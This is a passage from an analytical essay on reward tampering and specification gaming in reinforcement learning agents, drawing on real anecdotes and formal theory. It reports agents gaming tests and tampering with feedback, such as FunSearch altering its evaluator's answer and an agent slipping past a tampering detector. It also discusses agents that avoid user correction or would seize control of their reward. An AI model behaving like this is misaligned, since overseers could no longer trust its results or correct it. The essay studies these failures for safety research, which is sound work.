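The post puts software bugs under a separate problem, mistaken assumptions about the setting. Its example is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the bug matters less than the designer's false assumption about how the simulated world worked. The designer of a real traffic system might similarly assume that the routing software has no security holes. By this reasoning, the blinking platforms in Q\*bert reflect a mistaken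 assumption about the game rather than tampering, which better fits what is known about them.

The post's examples of this narrower category of tampering are both imagined. In one, a traffic system changes what its users want, and in the other, an advanced AI takes over its computer to set its own reward. The post's real cases, such as the boat and the flipped Lego block, all illustrate the other problems.

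Whether tampering counts as specification gaming is also debatable, because the definition requires the agent to satisfy the literal objective. An AI that sets its reward signal to a high value satisfies the objective if it is "make this signal high", but not if it is the rule that the designer wrote, because the AI has replaced the rule's output without meeting the rule's conditions. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any extra rewards as well as the main reward function. Their definition can then cover tampering, but the word "literal" means much less.

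Their main argument for taking the subject seriously is that specification errors matter more as algorithms improve. A weak algorithm may miss an intricate exploit and settle for something close to the intended behaviour, while a strong one finds the exploit. They add that, for someone testing algorithms, finding a loophole is even a good sign. They compare the flipped Lego block with move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts and proved pivotal. Both were unexpected solutions, but only move 37 was welcome, because its task was better specified.

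Q\*bert is weak support for this argument. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also trained a more specialised evolutionary method on the game, and its best full-length run averaged only 12,775 points. But across 24 comparisons of the two methods on eight games, the one that found the bug did significantly better in nine and significantly worse in seven, so it was not clearly the stronger algorithm and may just have been luckier on Q\*bert.

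Better evidence came later, from the dungeon game NetHack. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. Klissarov's team gave the agent extra reward based on a language model's judgement of what looked like progress. The agent succeeded in 40% of games, far more often than the team had expected, but it did so through an exploit that agents trained with earlier algorithms had not found. The team suspected that their method explored the game more thoroughly and so exposed the agent to rarer features.

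### The 2026 sequel

That story comes from *AI Finds A Way*, which Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026. Its six authors include Krakovna, along with Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, who led the 2018 collection. *AI Finds A Way* contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of more than 100 researchers. Some of the anecdotes are successes, such as move 37.

Interest from AI safety researchers was part of the reason for the sequel. In their call for stories, Dharna and colleagues said that safety researchers had used the 2018 collection in their papers and courses, including a course at Berkeley. They asked for any case in which AI had surprised its creators, especially if it might seem unsafe, and approached some researchers who had told them stories over drinks at conferences. They credited contributors by name instead of offering co-authorship, which had caused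 many difficulties the first time.

Dharna and colleagues mostly leave out staged tests of whether a system will manipulate or coerce people, because they want behaviour that emerged during research on something else. The same principle would presumably exclude the tomato-watering gridworld, whose designers included a bucket to see whether agents would use it. The principle therefore leaves out the experiments that draw most on the theory.

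Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing, and divide it into flawed rewards and flawed environments. They admit that the line between the two is fuzzy. In one case, researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the game StarCraft II. The agents learned to leave the area in which they had control, so that the game's own AI took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the edge of the area, so Dharna and colleagues class it as a flaw in the environment. If the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

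They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2020 post and the 2022 paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* for their definition of reward hacking. They also cite the 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell when they discuss shaping rewards. But their long reference list contains nothing by Ring and Orseau or Marcus Hutter, and Everitt appears only as a co-author of a paper that Leike led. Krakovna certainly knew this literature and Lehman had cited some of it, but they evidently didn't need it to collect and explain the stories.

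The theory would have been useful for at least two of them. One concerns FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems and an automatic evaluator runs them. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had found the correct answer in the evaluator's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. This is reward tampering, much like deleting the answer files. It also supports Krakovna's suggestion about limited actions, because a system that writes programs can reach parts of a computer that an agent limited to a joystick can't. Dharna and colleagues point out that programs can influence their own evaluation, but they tell this story in a chapter on scientific discovery and do not call it tampering.

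The other is the NetHack agent, which stayed on the first level and hunted for a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. After eating one, the agent saw every nearby monster change its appearance at each step, and eventually one looked like the Oracle. The reward function checked only whether an Oracle symbol was next to the agent, so it recorded a success. This is input tampering, because the agent altered the reward function's input without changing the function itself. It matches Ring and Orseau's delusion box much more closely than anything in the 2018 collection. It is also what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had hoped to see in 2016, a delusion box that arose naturally in a game.

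## How did theorists of reward tampering use the real cases?

Theorists used the real cases mainly as illustrations and built their arguments on imaginary ones. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised in 2021), Everitt and colleagues worked out what several ideal agents would do in a small world of rocks and diamonds. They also listed eight examples of tampering, but none is an observed case of a learning program doing it. Several of the same researchers then took an idea from the theory, rather than from an accident, and built a simulated world in which agents could disturb their own feedback. Ordinary agents usually did so.

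### Reading motives from a diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs where squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events, and diamonds for utilities, which the agent tries to maximise. A solid arrow means that one thing affects another, and a dotted arrow into a decision represents what the agent knows when it decides. The diagrams combine influence diagrams, which came from decision analysis in the 1980s, with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect.

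A diagram of the cleaning robot would include two routes from its action to its reward:

$$\text{action} \to \text{floor} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{reward software} \to \text{reward}$$

An agent can affect only what lies downstream of its decisions, and it can gain only by changing what lies upstream of a utility. Anything that meets both conditions may therefore be an instrumental goal, something the agent would change to get more reward. The floor and the software both meet them, but a light on the robot's casing that affects nothing else is not upstream of a utility.

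Suppose a robot's camera lens affects its reward only through the robot's later decisions. The robot can then gain from changing the lens only by seeing better, so it has a reason to wipe the lens but not to tape over it. The 2019 version of the paper counts an incentive as a tampering incentive only if the agent benefits from control rather than information.

The method can show that a route exists, but not how much the agent would gain from it or whether the agent would ever find it. Everitt and colleagues accept that training methods, data and luck also affect what agents do in practice. They study incentives to understand how agents far more capable than today's would behave. Most of their remedies change what the agent maximises to remove the unwanted route.

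### Four agents among rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a grid in which an agent moves rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. At each step the agent receives

$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

where each $\theta$ is either +1 or −1. The designer intends +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with the two values the wrong way round, so at first it earns points for rocks. If it walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both values. Two other tiles let the agent flip the values itself.

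An ordinary Markov decision process doesn't mark any part of the world as a reward function, so Everitt and colleagues have to state which behaviour counts as tampering. In this grid, the agent tampers if it steps on either of the two tiles or detours round the user. Avoiding a correction therefore counts as tampering, even if the agent never changes the values.

A standard agent maximises the reward it will receive. The grid contains one diamond and two rocks, so the agent's optimal plan is to set the reward values of diamonds and rocks both to +1 and gather everything. If all three objects fit in the goal area, the agent observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2, or −1.

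Everitt and colleagues remove the motive with the remedy from Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, in which the agent judges the future by its present reward function. They call this current-reward-function optimisation. If $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the pair of values then in force, an agent choosing at time $k$ maximises the second of these sums instead of the first:

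$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Suppose the agent considers making diamonds worth +1 and gathering everything. This would earn 3 points a step by the new values, but only 2 − 1 = 1 by the current values. Gathering just the rocks earns 2, so the agent leaves the tile alone, even though it would have earned more if the values had been more generous from the start.

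The agent's values may also change in the future. If somebody corrects those values halfway through, the agent may push rocks into the goal area and then have to push them out again. Everitt and colleagues call such self-defeating behaviour time-inconsistency, or TI. A TI-considering agent plans for future changes, as Omohundro had argued a capable machine would. It predicts that visiting the user would make it start gathering diamonds, which its current values punish, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though its values would never change, an idea borrowed from work by Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. It heads for the rocks, walks over the user on the way, and gathers diamonds once its values have changed.

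The fourth agent is a direct learner. It tries to maximise the intended reward, which it doesn't know, and treats whatever the user tells it as evidence of that reward. If it knows that the user is reliable, it goes to the user as soon as it can.

| Agent | What it does in the grid | Intended reward per step at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both values to +1 and gathers everything | −1 |
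| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers the rocks | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | Walks over the user and gathers the diamond | 1 |
| Direct learner | Goes straight to the user and gathers the diamond | 1 |

The TI-considering agent does worst by the designer's standard. Although it never touches its reward function, it protects values that were wrong from the start. The TI-ignoring agent does well partly because of the layout. It starts with a wall on its right and the user directly below, so the shortest way to the rocks crosses the user's tile. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks.

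These are deductions about optimal agents, not results from trained ones. Everitt and colleagues do suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring, while some versions of SARSA, a close relative, may be TI-considering.

### What the results assume

The results for the two current-reward-function agents depend on what the reward function can affect. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is private, meaning it influences the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also assume that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on what the reward function is at that point. Under these assumptions, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function.

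The TI-considering agent also requires the assumption that the reward function carries no information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might alter the reward function to learn from the user's reaction. Under all three assumptions, the only goal this agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. Everitt and colleagues say these conditions would be easy to miss without a diagram, because each corresponds to an arrow missing from the diagram.

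Designers have to choose between a TI-considering agent, which guards its reward function against accidents but also against the user, and a TI-ignoring agent, which accepts corrections but doesn't plan for them. The 2019 version describes an agent that can launch a diamond-making process. The user will later stop rewarding diamonds, but by then nobody will be able to halt the process. A TI-ignoring agent launches it anyway, because it currently earns points for diamonds.

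Direct learners need similar assumptions about the information the user provides. If these hold, the agent will only try to influence that information to make it more revealing. Even then, it might forcibly interrogate the user. The designer must also specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants, because the agent can't learn this without observing the intended reward, which it never does. An agent that assumes users are roughly rational could misread a user it had manipulated. An earlier version of the paper includes a fool who will tell the agent that rocks and diamonds are both valuable. The agent can disregard the fool if it knows the fool would say this whatever the user wanted.

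A designer can avoid specifying this relation by using a counterfactual agent. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then tries to maximize that function. It can learn from experience how the user's corrections normally come about. But it may ignore a correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy.

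### Counterfeit diamonds

In a second grid, the reward function receives only the block of four tiles that the agent sees. Two special tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to this view. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped to the camera lens, which follow the agent as it moves. An agent that fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area can appear to have up to four diamonds there, although the grid contains only one. In this unwanted route to reward, the agent's action changes how observations form, which changes the observation and then the reward.

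One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the job, there is a reward function that rewards only that way of acting. In this grid, it would reward the agent for moving one step up and one step right, then stopping. Dewey had argued in 2011 that tampering leaves evidence in an agent's history, and this result is an exact version of his point. But, as Everitt and colleagues admit, a designer who knows which steps to reward could simply program the agent to take them.

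The other remedy generalises Hibbard's, in which utility depends on hidden states in the agent's model of the world. Everitt and colleagues let the reward depend on the agent's belief state, $B_t$, which is the summary of its history that it uses to predict its next observation. This could be a list of probabilities for hidden states, much as in Hibbard's proposal, or the internal state of a neural network.

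In the grid, the agent sees clearly at first, and it can clear its view again by trying to add a fifth fake. To predict what it will see after that, it must track the real diamonds. A reward based on those beliefs can therefore encourage it to move the real diamond. If the fakes were permanent and covered everything, the real diamonds would not affect anything the agent saw, and its beliefs might stop representing them.

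A belief-based reward can fail if the agent keeps learning, because retraining can change what the agent's internal numbers mean. One predictor might record 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that read the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent may therefore try to preserve its old predictor. A TI-ignoring agent has no such goal, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the predictor is private.

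Everitt and colleagues say the second remedy solves input tampering only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. If it doesn't, the agent can earn reward by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets. That would be specification gaming again, with beliefs in place of photographs, and the paper offers no remedy for it.

### Eight examples of tampering

Each of the two main parts of the revised paper opens with four examples, which Everitt and colleagues label real, partly real or hypothetical. The two real examples are the rats with electrodes in their brains and people who build virtual reality headsets, partly to fool their own brains into rewarding them for more exciting surroundings. The partly real example is the Super Mario bug that lets a player run any code, though no learning agent is known to have used the bug.

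The remaining five examples are hypothetical, including the delusion box and a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Two of the five concern agents that gather diamonds, and the grids represent these two. Everitt and colleagues' formal claims do not depend on the rats, the headsets or Super Mario.

The real examples give some reason to believe that tampering isn't purely imaginary, but they are weak evidence about machines, because an experimenter wired the rats, and people who wear virtual reality headsets generally know that the scene is false and take the headset off again.

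The 2018 list by Everitt and Hutter included three real cases: the CoastRunners boat, the Road Runner agent and the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. This paper leaves out the boat and the Road Runner agent because they are cases of gaming, and it deals only with tampering. Its scope therefore excludes most of the well-documented failures of learning agents. The paper cites the collections by Krakovna and by Lehman and their colleagues only to contrast tampering with gaming.

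Everitt and Hutter's 2019 version treated tampering with the feedback that trains a reward function as a third type of tampering. The revision instead includes learning from such feedback among the remedies for reward function tampering. It was published in a peer-reviewed journal, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as additional authors.

The paper also leaves out the Q\*bert agent, which is odder once Krakovna is a coauthor, because she had classed its blinking-platforms bug as tampering. It also omits the program that deleted its target files. In the 2019 version, an agent tampers when it changes the objective to match reality, for example by making every label count as correct. The deletion fits this description almost perfectly, since every program got a perfect score once the files were gone.

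The paper doesn't explain these omissions. Q\*bert would have been a poor example because nobody knows what its bug did. The deleted files are a clearer case of interference, but the program had no goal, so the case would have been of little use in a paper about instrumental goals.

However, leaving out the deletion hides a limitation of the remedies. They take away an agent's reason to tamper, so they would not have stopped a program that deleted the files without having one. The researchers could have prevented the deletion by keeping the files out of the program's reach, much as Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code. Everitt and colleagues mention isolating the reward process, but expect a sufficiently capable agent to get round most defences. They are probably right about such agents, but the program that deleted the files had hardly any capability.

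The robot hand example is the hardest omission to explain. It was arguably input tampering by the paper's own test, the behavior came from a learning agent, and Krakovna and Everitt both helped write the 2020 post that describes it.

### Moving AIXI's parts into the world

In June 2019, two months before the first version of that paper, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami used similar diagrams in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* to list what an agent might take control of. They start from AIXI, whose inner workings the environment can't reach, and expose its parts to its own actions a few at a time. They identify six targets: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the process that produces observations, the belief, and the process that updates beliefs.

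Which of these the agent has reason to attack depends on what its reward is based on. False observations can help it if the reward depends on observations, but not if the reward depends directly on the state of the world. If the reward depends on beliefs, as Hibbard had recommended, a cleaning robot might edit the part of its memory that records how tidy it thinks the room is.

Majha and colleagues weren't sure whether an agent that updated its beliefs by the correct rules of probability would do this. The 2019 paper on reward tampering answers that the agent should judge a plan by its current beliefs about the future, not the beliefs it will hold later. The robot can predict that the room will still be dirty after it edits its memory, so it gains nothing from the edit.

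For their experiments, they adapted Aslanides's browser demonstration, in which a maze contained a tile that changed the agent's reward. One new tile made the reward function return the maximum in every state. Another replaced everything the agent would see with reward dispensers, and a third altered the observation process so that every location looked like a dispenser. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, while weaker ones sometimes missed it.

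Majha and colleagues don't give success rates, and their experiments cover only four of the six targets, leaving out both kinds of belief tampering. Another limitation, shared with the original demonstration, is that the agent knew the layout of the maze in advance, except for the dispenser.

They also define a wirehead-vulnerable agent as one that behaves differently from an agent whose actions can affect only the outside world. They concede that this definition may include desirable behaviour, such as an agent improving its own way of collecting data.

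Majha and colleagues' experiments came from the theory. They developed most of the work at the AI Safety Camp in Ávila, Spain, and thank Everitt for comments on their proposal. Their opening examples are rats, people with brain implants, and drugs. They use the CoastRunners boat only to illustrate specification gaming as distinct from wireheading, and conjecture that all misalignment is one or the other. Yet they cite Krakovna's list of gaming examples in a sentence about wireheading becoming more likely as agents become more intelligent, even though their own conjecture would class those examples as specification gaming.

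They believed that only Aslanides had tested predictions about wireheading before them, although DeepMind's gridworlds paper, which they cite, had already tested learning agents with the bucket that makes every plant look watered. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2019) studied whether Q-learning agents could become addicted in a slightly modified version of the game Snake. They drew on natural wireheading and its common forms, so this experiment too began with an analogy rather than a program that had misbehaved.

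### A reward made of two blocks

Kumar, Uesato and four colleagues at DeepMind, including Everitt, Krakovna and Legg, designed REALab (2020) so that tampering would follow from ordinary physics instead of a special rule. In this simulated three-dimensional world, an agent walks around collecting apples. It has no secure channel for its reward and has to read the reward from objects that it can push, carry and throw.

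The usual object is a pair of blocks, and the reward is the distance between them along one direction. Suppose the base block is at position 0. To send a reward of 1, the system puts the second block at position 1. If the agent carries the second block to position 30, it reads a reward of 30, but the system resets that block when it sends the next reward. Moving the base block has a lasting effect, because the system keeps placing the second block relative to the base's original position. If the agent pushes the base to −30, a reward of 1 reads as 31, and every later reward is also 30 too high.

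Kumar and colleagues describe this setting with a corrupt-feedback MDP, which extends the corrupt-reward MDP from 2017. The agent may put a question $K_t$ to its supervisor, who replies with feedback $D_{t+1}$. The agent then receives

$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

where $c$ represents whatever has happened to the message on the way. The feedback can be a reward, a demonstration or an opinion about a possible action. Unlike the 2017 model, this one leaves out bad rules, because Kumar and colleagues assume that the feedback is accurate when the supervisor sends it. It would therefore exclude the CoastRunners boat.

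In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple, worth 10, lies behind a door that the agent can unlock by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode. An agent trained on ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks, carried them about and ignored the apples. An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations gathered apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent received advice on the long-term value of each action, and at each step it chose the action with the highest advised value. It gathered apples until it happened to come close to a block, then picked up the block.

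The blocks are less artificial than the bucket, but the designers still put them there deliberately. The agents could complete the tasks without knowing that the blocks existed. In several experiments, the team had to adjust the distance to the blocks because agents didn't discover tampering when the blocks were too far away. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat REALab as a one-sided test. If a method fails there, designers should be very wary of using it in the real world, but a method that passes could still fail elsewhere. REALab also makes simplifying assumptions, such as that the agent can't alter its own code.

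REALab was not based on a real accident. Kumar and colleagues say that many of their design choices were inspired by Botworld, a simulated world from 2014 in which the agents are made of the same parts as everything else. They also mention *Core War*, in which programs can overwrite each other, and *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing blocks. Their examples of tampering are imaginary, such as an AI trading firm that believes it owns assets worth $1 million but could sell them for only $10.

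They do cite real evidence about people, which matters if a person provides the feedback. In one study, recommendation algorithms significantly changed how much users said they had enjoyed films and jokes. They add that most large experiments on political polarisation found only mild effects from such algorithms, in both directions.

### Feedback on a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used REALab to test a remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The same six researchers wrote both papers. They combined decoupled feedback with Paul Christiano's older idea of having a supervisor approve or disapprove of individual actions. At each step, the agent's policy chooses an action $a$ to carry out and, separately, an action $k$ to ask the supervisor about. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to the supervisor's opinion of it.

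Suppose gathering apples has an approval of 1 and tampering has an approval of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next feedback. The agent does each half the time. If it receives feedback on the action it has just taken, it gets 1 for gathering and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If it instead asks for feedback on a separately chosen action, the extra 10 arrives half the time whichever action it asks about. It then gets an average of 6 for gathering and 5 for tampering, so it learns to gather.

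The proof for policy gradients, a family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly, follows the same reasoning. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of $k$ in state $s$, and $c_{s'}$ the amount that tampering has added. The average adjustment to the policy is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

where $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the change that would make $k$ more likely. Making one action more likely makes the others less so, and these changes average out to zero. Since $a$ and $k$ are independent, the added amount multiplies that zero and disappears.

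Q-learning needs an extra correction. An agent that favours tampering tends both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so inflated feedback arrives mostly when it is asking about tampering. Uesato and colleagues compensate by making each update smaller when the agent was likely to ask about that action. They ran the two-action example 100 times with each method. The agent favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs with the corrected algorithm, 15 with the uncorrected one, and none without decoupling.

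They then trained neural-network agents on the task with the locked door. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than 10:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards plus a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
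| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a reasonable estimate of how often agents move them by chance. The better decoupled agent moved them at the same rate.

Approval produced most of the improvement, even without decoupling. An approval agent considers only the feedback on its next action, so it has no reason to cross the room to reach a block. But when it came across one while gathering apples, it threw the block to raise its feedback and then returned to the apples. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering. On a second task, nearly all the approval agents tampered in just 1% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Uesato and colleagues attributed this to the supervisor's disapproval of tampering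 in that task.

Each result is an average over two training runs, with 5,000 test episodes. Tampering rates differed between runs by less than three percentage points, except with ordinary rewards, where they differed by 20. In another test on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and four actions, decoupled approval reached at least 80% of the supervisor's own score on every problem, while approval alone did so on 35% of them.

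The supervisor in these experiments was far better than a real one would be. It was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, and it judged actions over about 100 million steps, which no person could do. The proof also assumes that tampering raises the feedback for every question equally. An action that raised only its own rating would break this assumption, and Uesato and colleagues think such actions are likely in the real world. They acknowledge that the assumption doesn't strictly hold even in REALab, so the proof doesn't guarantee the low tampering rates found there.

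Their new contribution was a remedy that came with both a proof and a working agent. They also describe their work as the first they know of to study tampering incentives experimentally in agents with neural networks, but the agents that stood under the bucket in 2017 had neural networks too.

The tampering detector produced a result much more like the old anecdotes. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering, penalised the agent whenever the network flagged it, and ended the episode if the estimated probability of tampering was above 50%. The detector worked well on an agent that had trained without it, stopping 98% of episodes. But an agent that trained with the detector eventually found a gap in the rule against tampering, which is specification gaming. It learned to spin between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in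 46% of episodes.

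## Did trained agents behave as the theory of ideal agents said?

Once trained agents had found a way to forge their reward, they generally kept using it, as the theory predicted. But the theory was a poor guide to whether they would find one. An ideal agent forges its reward because it has worked out that doing so will get it more reward, whereas a trained agent may do so only because an action it once took by chance was followed by reward. In 2022 this difference led to a dispute about whether trained agents would seek reward at all.

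### An exploit the agent never tries

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, set out the objection in an essay called "Reward is not the optimization target". AIXI seeks reward by definition, because its formula tells it to pick whichever action leads to the most. An agent trained by policy gradients contains no such formula. It acts, some reward follows, and the training algorithm adjusts its network. In the simplest version, the adjustment after action $a$ in state $s$ is

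$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ is a small step size, $r$ is the reward that followed, $b$ is the usual reward, and the last term is the direction that makes $a$ more likely. Reward appears only as a multiplier on something the agent has already done. An action that it never takes contributes nothing, however much reward it would have brought.

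Suppose the cleaning robot earns 1 point a shift for cleaning and would earn 100 for opening a panel. If it starts out opening the panel in one shift in a million, and training lasts 10,000 shifts, there is about a 1% chance that it will ever open it. If it never does, it learns to clean, and the 100 points have no effect on it. If it starts out opening the panel in one shift in a thousand, it will probably do so about ten times even without reinforcement, and each success makes the next more likely. Raising the reward to a million points would not make the first attempt happen any sooner, whereas AIXI would compare the rewards before acting.

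Turner also argued that an agent that understands the panel might still leave it alone. Training has strengthened whatever in the network was getting floors clean. If the robot now pursues clean floors, it can predict that taking the reward would train it to care about panels instead, so it has a reason not to take it. Omohundro's chess machine refuses to inflate its count of wins for much the same reason.

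The objection is strongest for algorithms that learn only from actions they have taken. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, notes that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and thought reward was the target for a broad range of algorithms. An agent with a model of the world might predict what the panel does without opening it. A network trained by a simple method might also learn to plan internally, so the method's simplicity would give little assurance that the network won't pursue reward.

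### The number on the box

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Marcus Hutter (who devised AIXI) and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with its reward. They consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes, and conclude that it can never rule out that its goal is to receive certain observations rather than to bring about what those observations represent.

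In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both the hypothesis that its reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward equals the number the camera sees. If the box shows 0.4, the agent can hold a paper marked 1.0 in front of the camera. It receives 1.0, which refutes the first hypothesis. Its best plan is then to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering.

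The argument depends on six assumptions. Cohen names exceptions to most of them:

| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | A narrow task that needs no such reasoning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of finding out | An agent that Cohen designed to behave otherwise |
| It doesn't start out almost certain that the reward comes from the box | A chess program, for which "winning pays" is far simpler than a theory about its computer |
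| Testing the hypotheses costs little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would give it control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, which cares only about rewards it gets before the door opens |
| It can defeat less capable opponents who try to stop it | Cohen offers no exception |

Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because he thinks the boat race makes people think a more careful designer could have avoided the problem. The magic box measures exactly what the designer wants, and the agent still covers the box.

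### What is left of the disagreement

Cohen answers Turner in the episode by arguing that an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to find out what counts as success in each one. It must therefore treat something it observes, such as the score, as information about its goal, and it may be able to tamper with anything it observes. Cohen also finds it hard to believe that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to.

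Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, and Cohen accepts that a chess program might simply pursue victory, although Cohen would say it has an enormous built-in bias towards the view that reward comes from winning. But they disagree about what training will produce in an agent that can do many things.

The weakest step in Cohen's argument is the inference that an agent that uses a signal will want the signal itself. A cook reads an order slip to find out what a customer wants, and gains nothing by writing an easier order on it unless the cook's aim is to match the slip. If training gives an agent a firm enough idea of what its signals are for, the third assumption fails. Cohen's idealised agent has no such idea, because he defines its goal as whatever the signals turn out to indicate.

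Turner's position also has a gap, because an agent that doesn't want reward may want something that usually comes with it. Cohen's example is a chatbot whose goal is to hear its user say something like "perfect, that's great". It could tamper with the microphone without having any concept of reward.

The podcast's hosts raise evolution as a counterexample, because it selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people don't consciously pursue that. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can test a tendency only in real lives. A training algorithm with a model of the world can also test an agent in imagined situations, so it could correct a habit that would fail in new circumstances before they arose. This reply is reasonable for algorithms that train on imagined experience, but it doesn't apply to those that use only real trials.

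### The agent that ate the yellow mold

The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal is a good test of both views because nobody built the exploit for it. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) gave agents a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle. An extra reward for progress came from the language model Llama 2, which read pairs of game messages and chose one from each pair, such as a message that a door had opened. A smaller network learned from these choices to score messages, and the agent earned less each time a message was repeated.

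With both rewards, the agent completed the task in about 30% of games, although Dharna and colleagues later put the figure at 40%. The agent had to survive for thousands of turns until it found a yellow mold, then eat it to start hallucinating. It then had to stop attacking monsters and stay alive near one until the hallucination made that monster look like the Oracle.

In Ring and Orseau's notation, the hallucination is the function $d_t$ that falsifies the observation before the reward function receives it. But the agent could only switch on a random, temporary version of $d_t$, not write its own.

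The hallucinating agent most resembles the goal seeker among Ring and Orseau's four agents, which also loses contact with the world. It could no longer tell which monsters were dangerous but still had to survive them. It had no reason to defend its forged reward, because the task ended as soon as the 50 points arrived.

How the agent learned the trick supports Turner. An agent trained on the 50 points alone never found it, although it would have earned just as much reward. When the team reworded Llama 2's instructions without changing their meaning much, the agent learned to go down and look for the real Oracle. The rewording altered the extra rewards, so it could have changed which route earned more, but it seems more likely to have changed what the agent happened to try. The agent could also learn the intended task. In a version where hallucinated Oracles didn't count, it still did well,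 though it succeeded less often.

The agent waits for one rare monster, eats it and then turns peaceful, which looks planned, but training could have built up this sequence from the last step backwards. Suppose an agent that eats most of what it kills sometimes eats a yellow mold and, on a few of those occasions, sees an Oracle. The 50 points would first make staying peaceful more likely, then eating molds, then surviving until a mold appeared. The agent would never need to represent that its observations were wrong, and we can't tell from its behaviour whether it did.

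### A forgery that cost reward

An agent can also forge a reward when doing so keeps it from earning later ones. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that OpenAI trained first on videos of people playing and then by reinforcement learning. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory even though the player hasn't made it. The reward function counted these phantom items. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table but had no table, so it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe or reach the later rewards that depended on one. The researchers suspected that this was the main reason training stalled.

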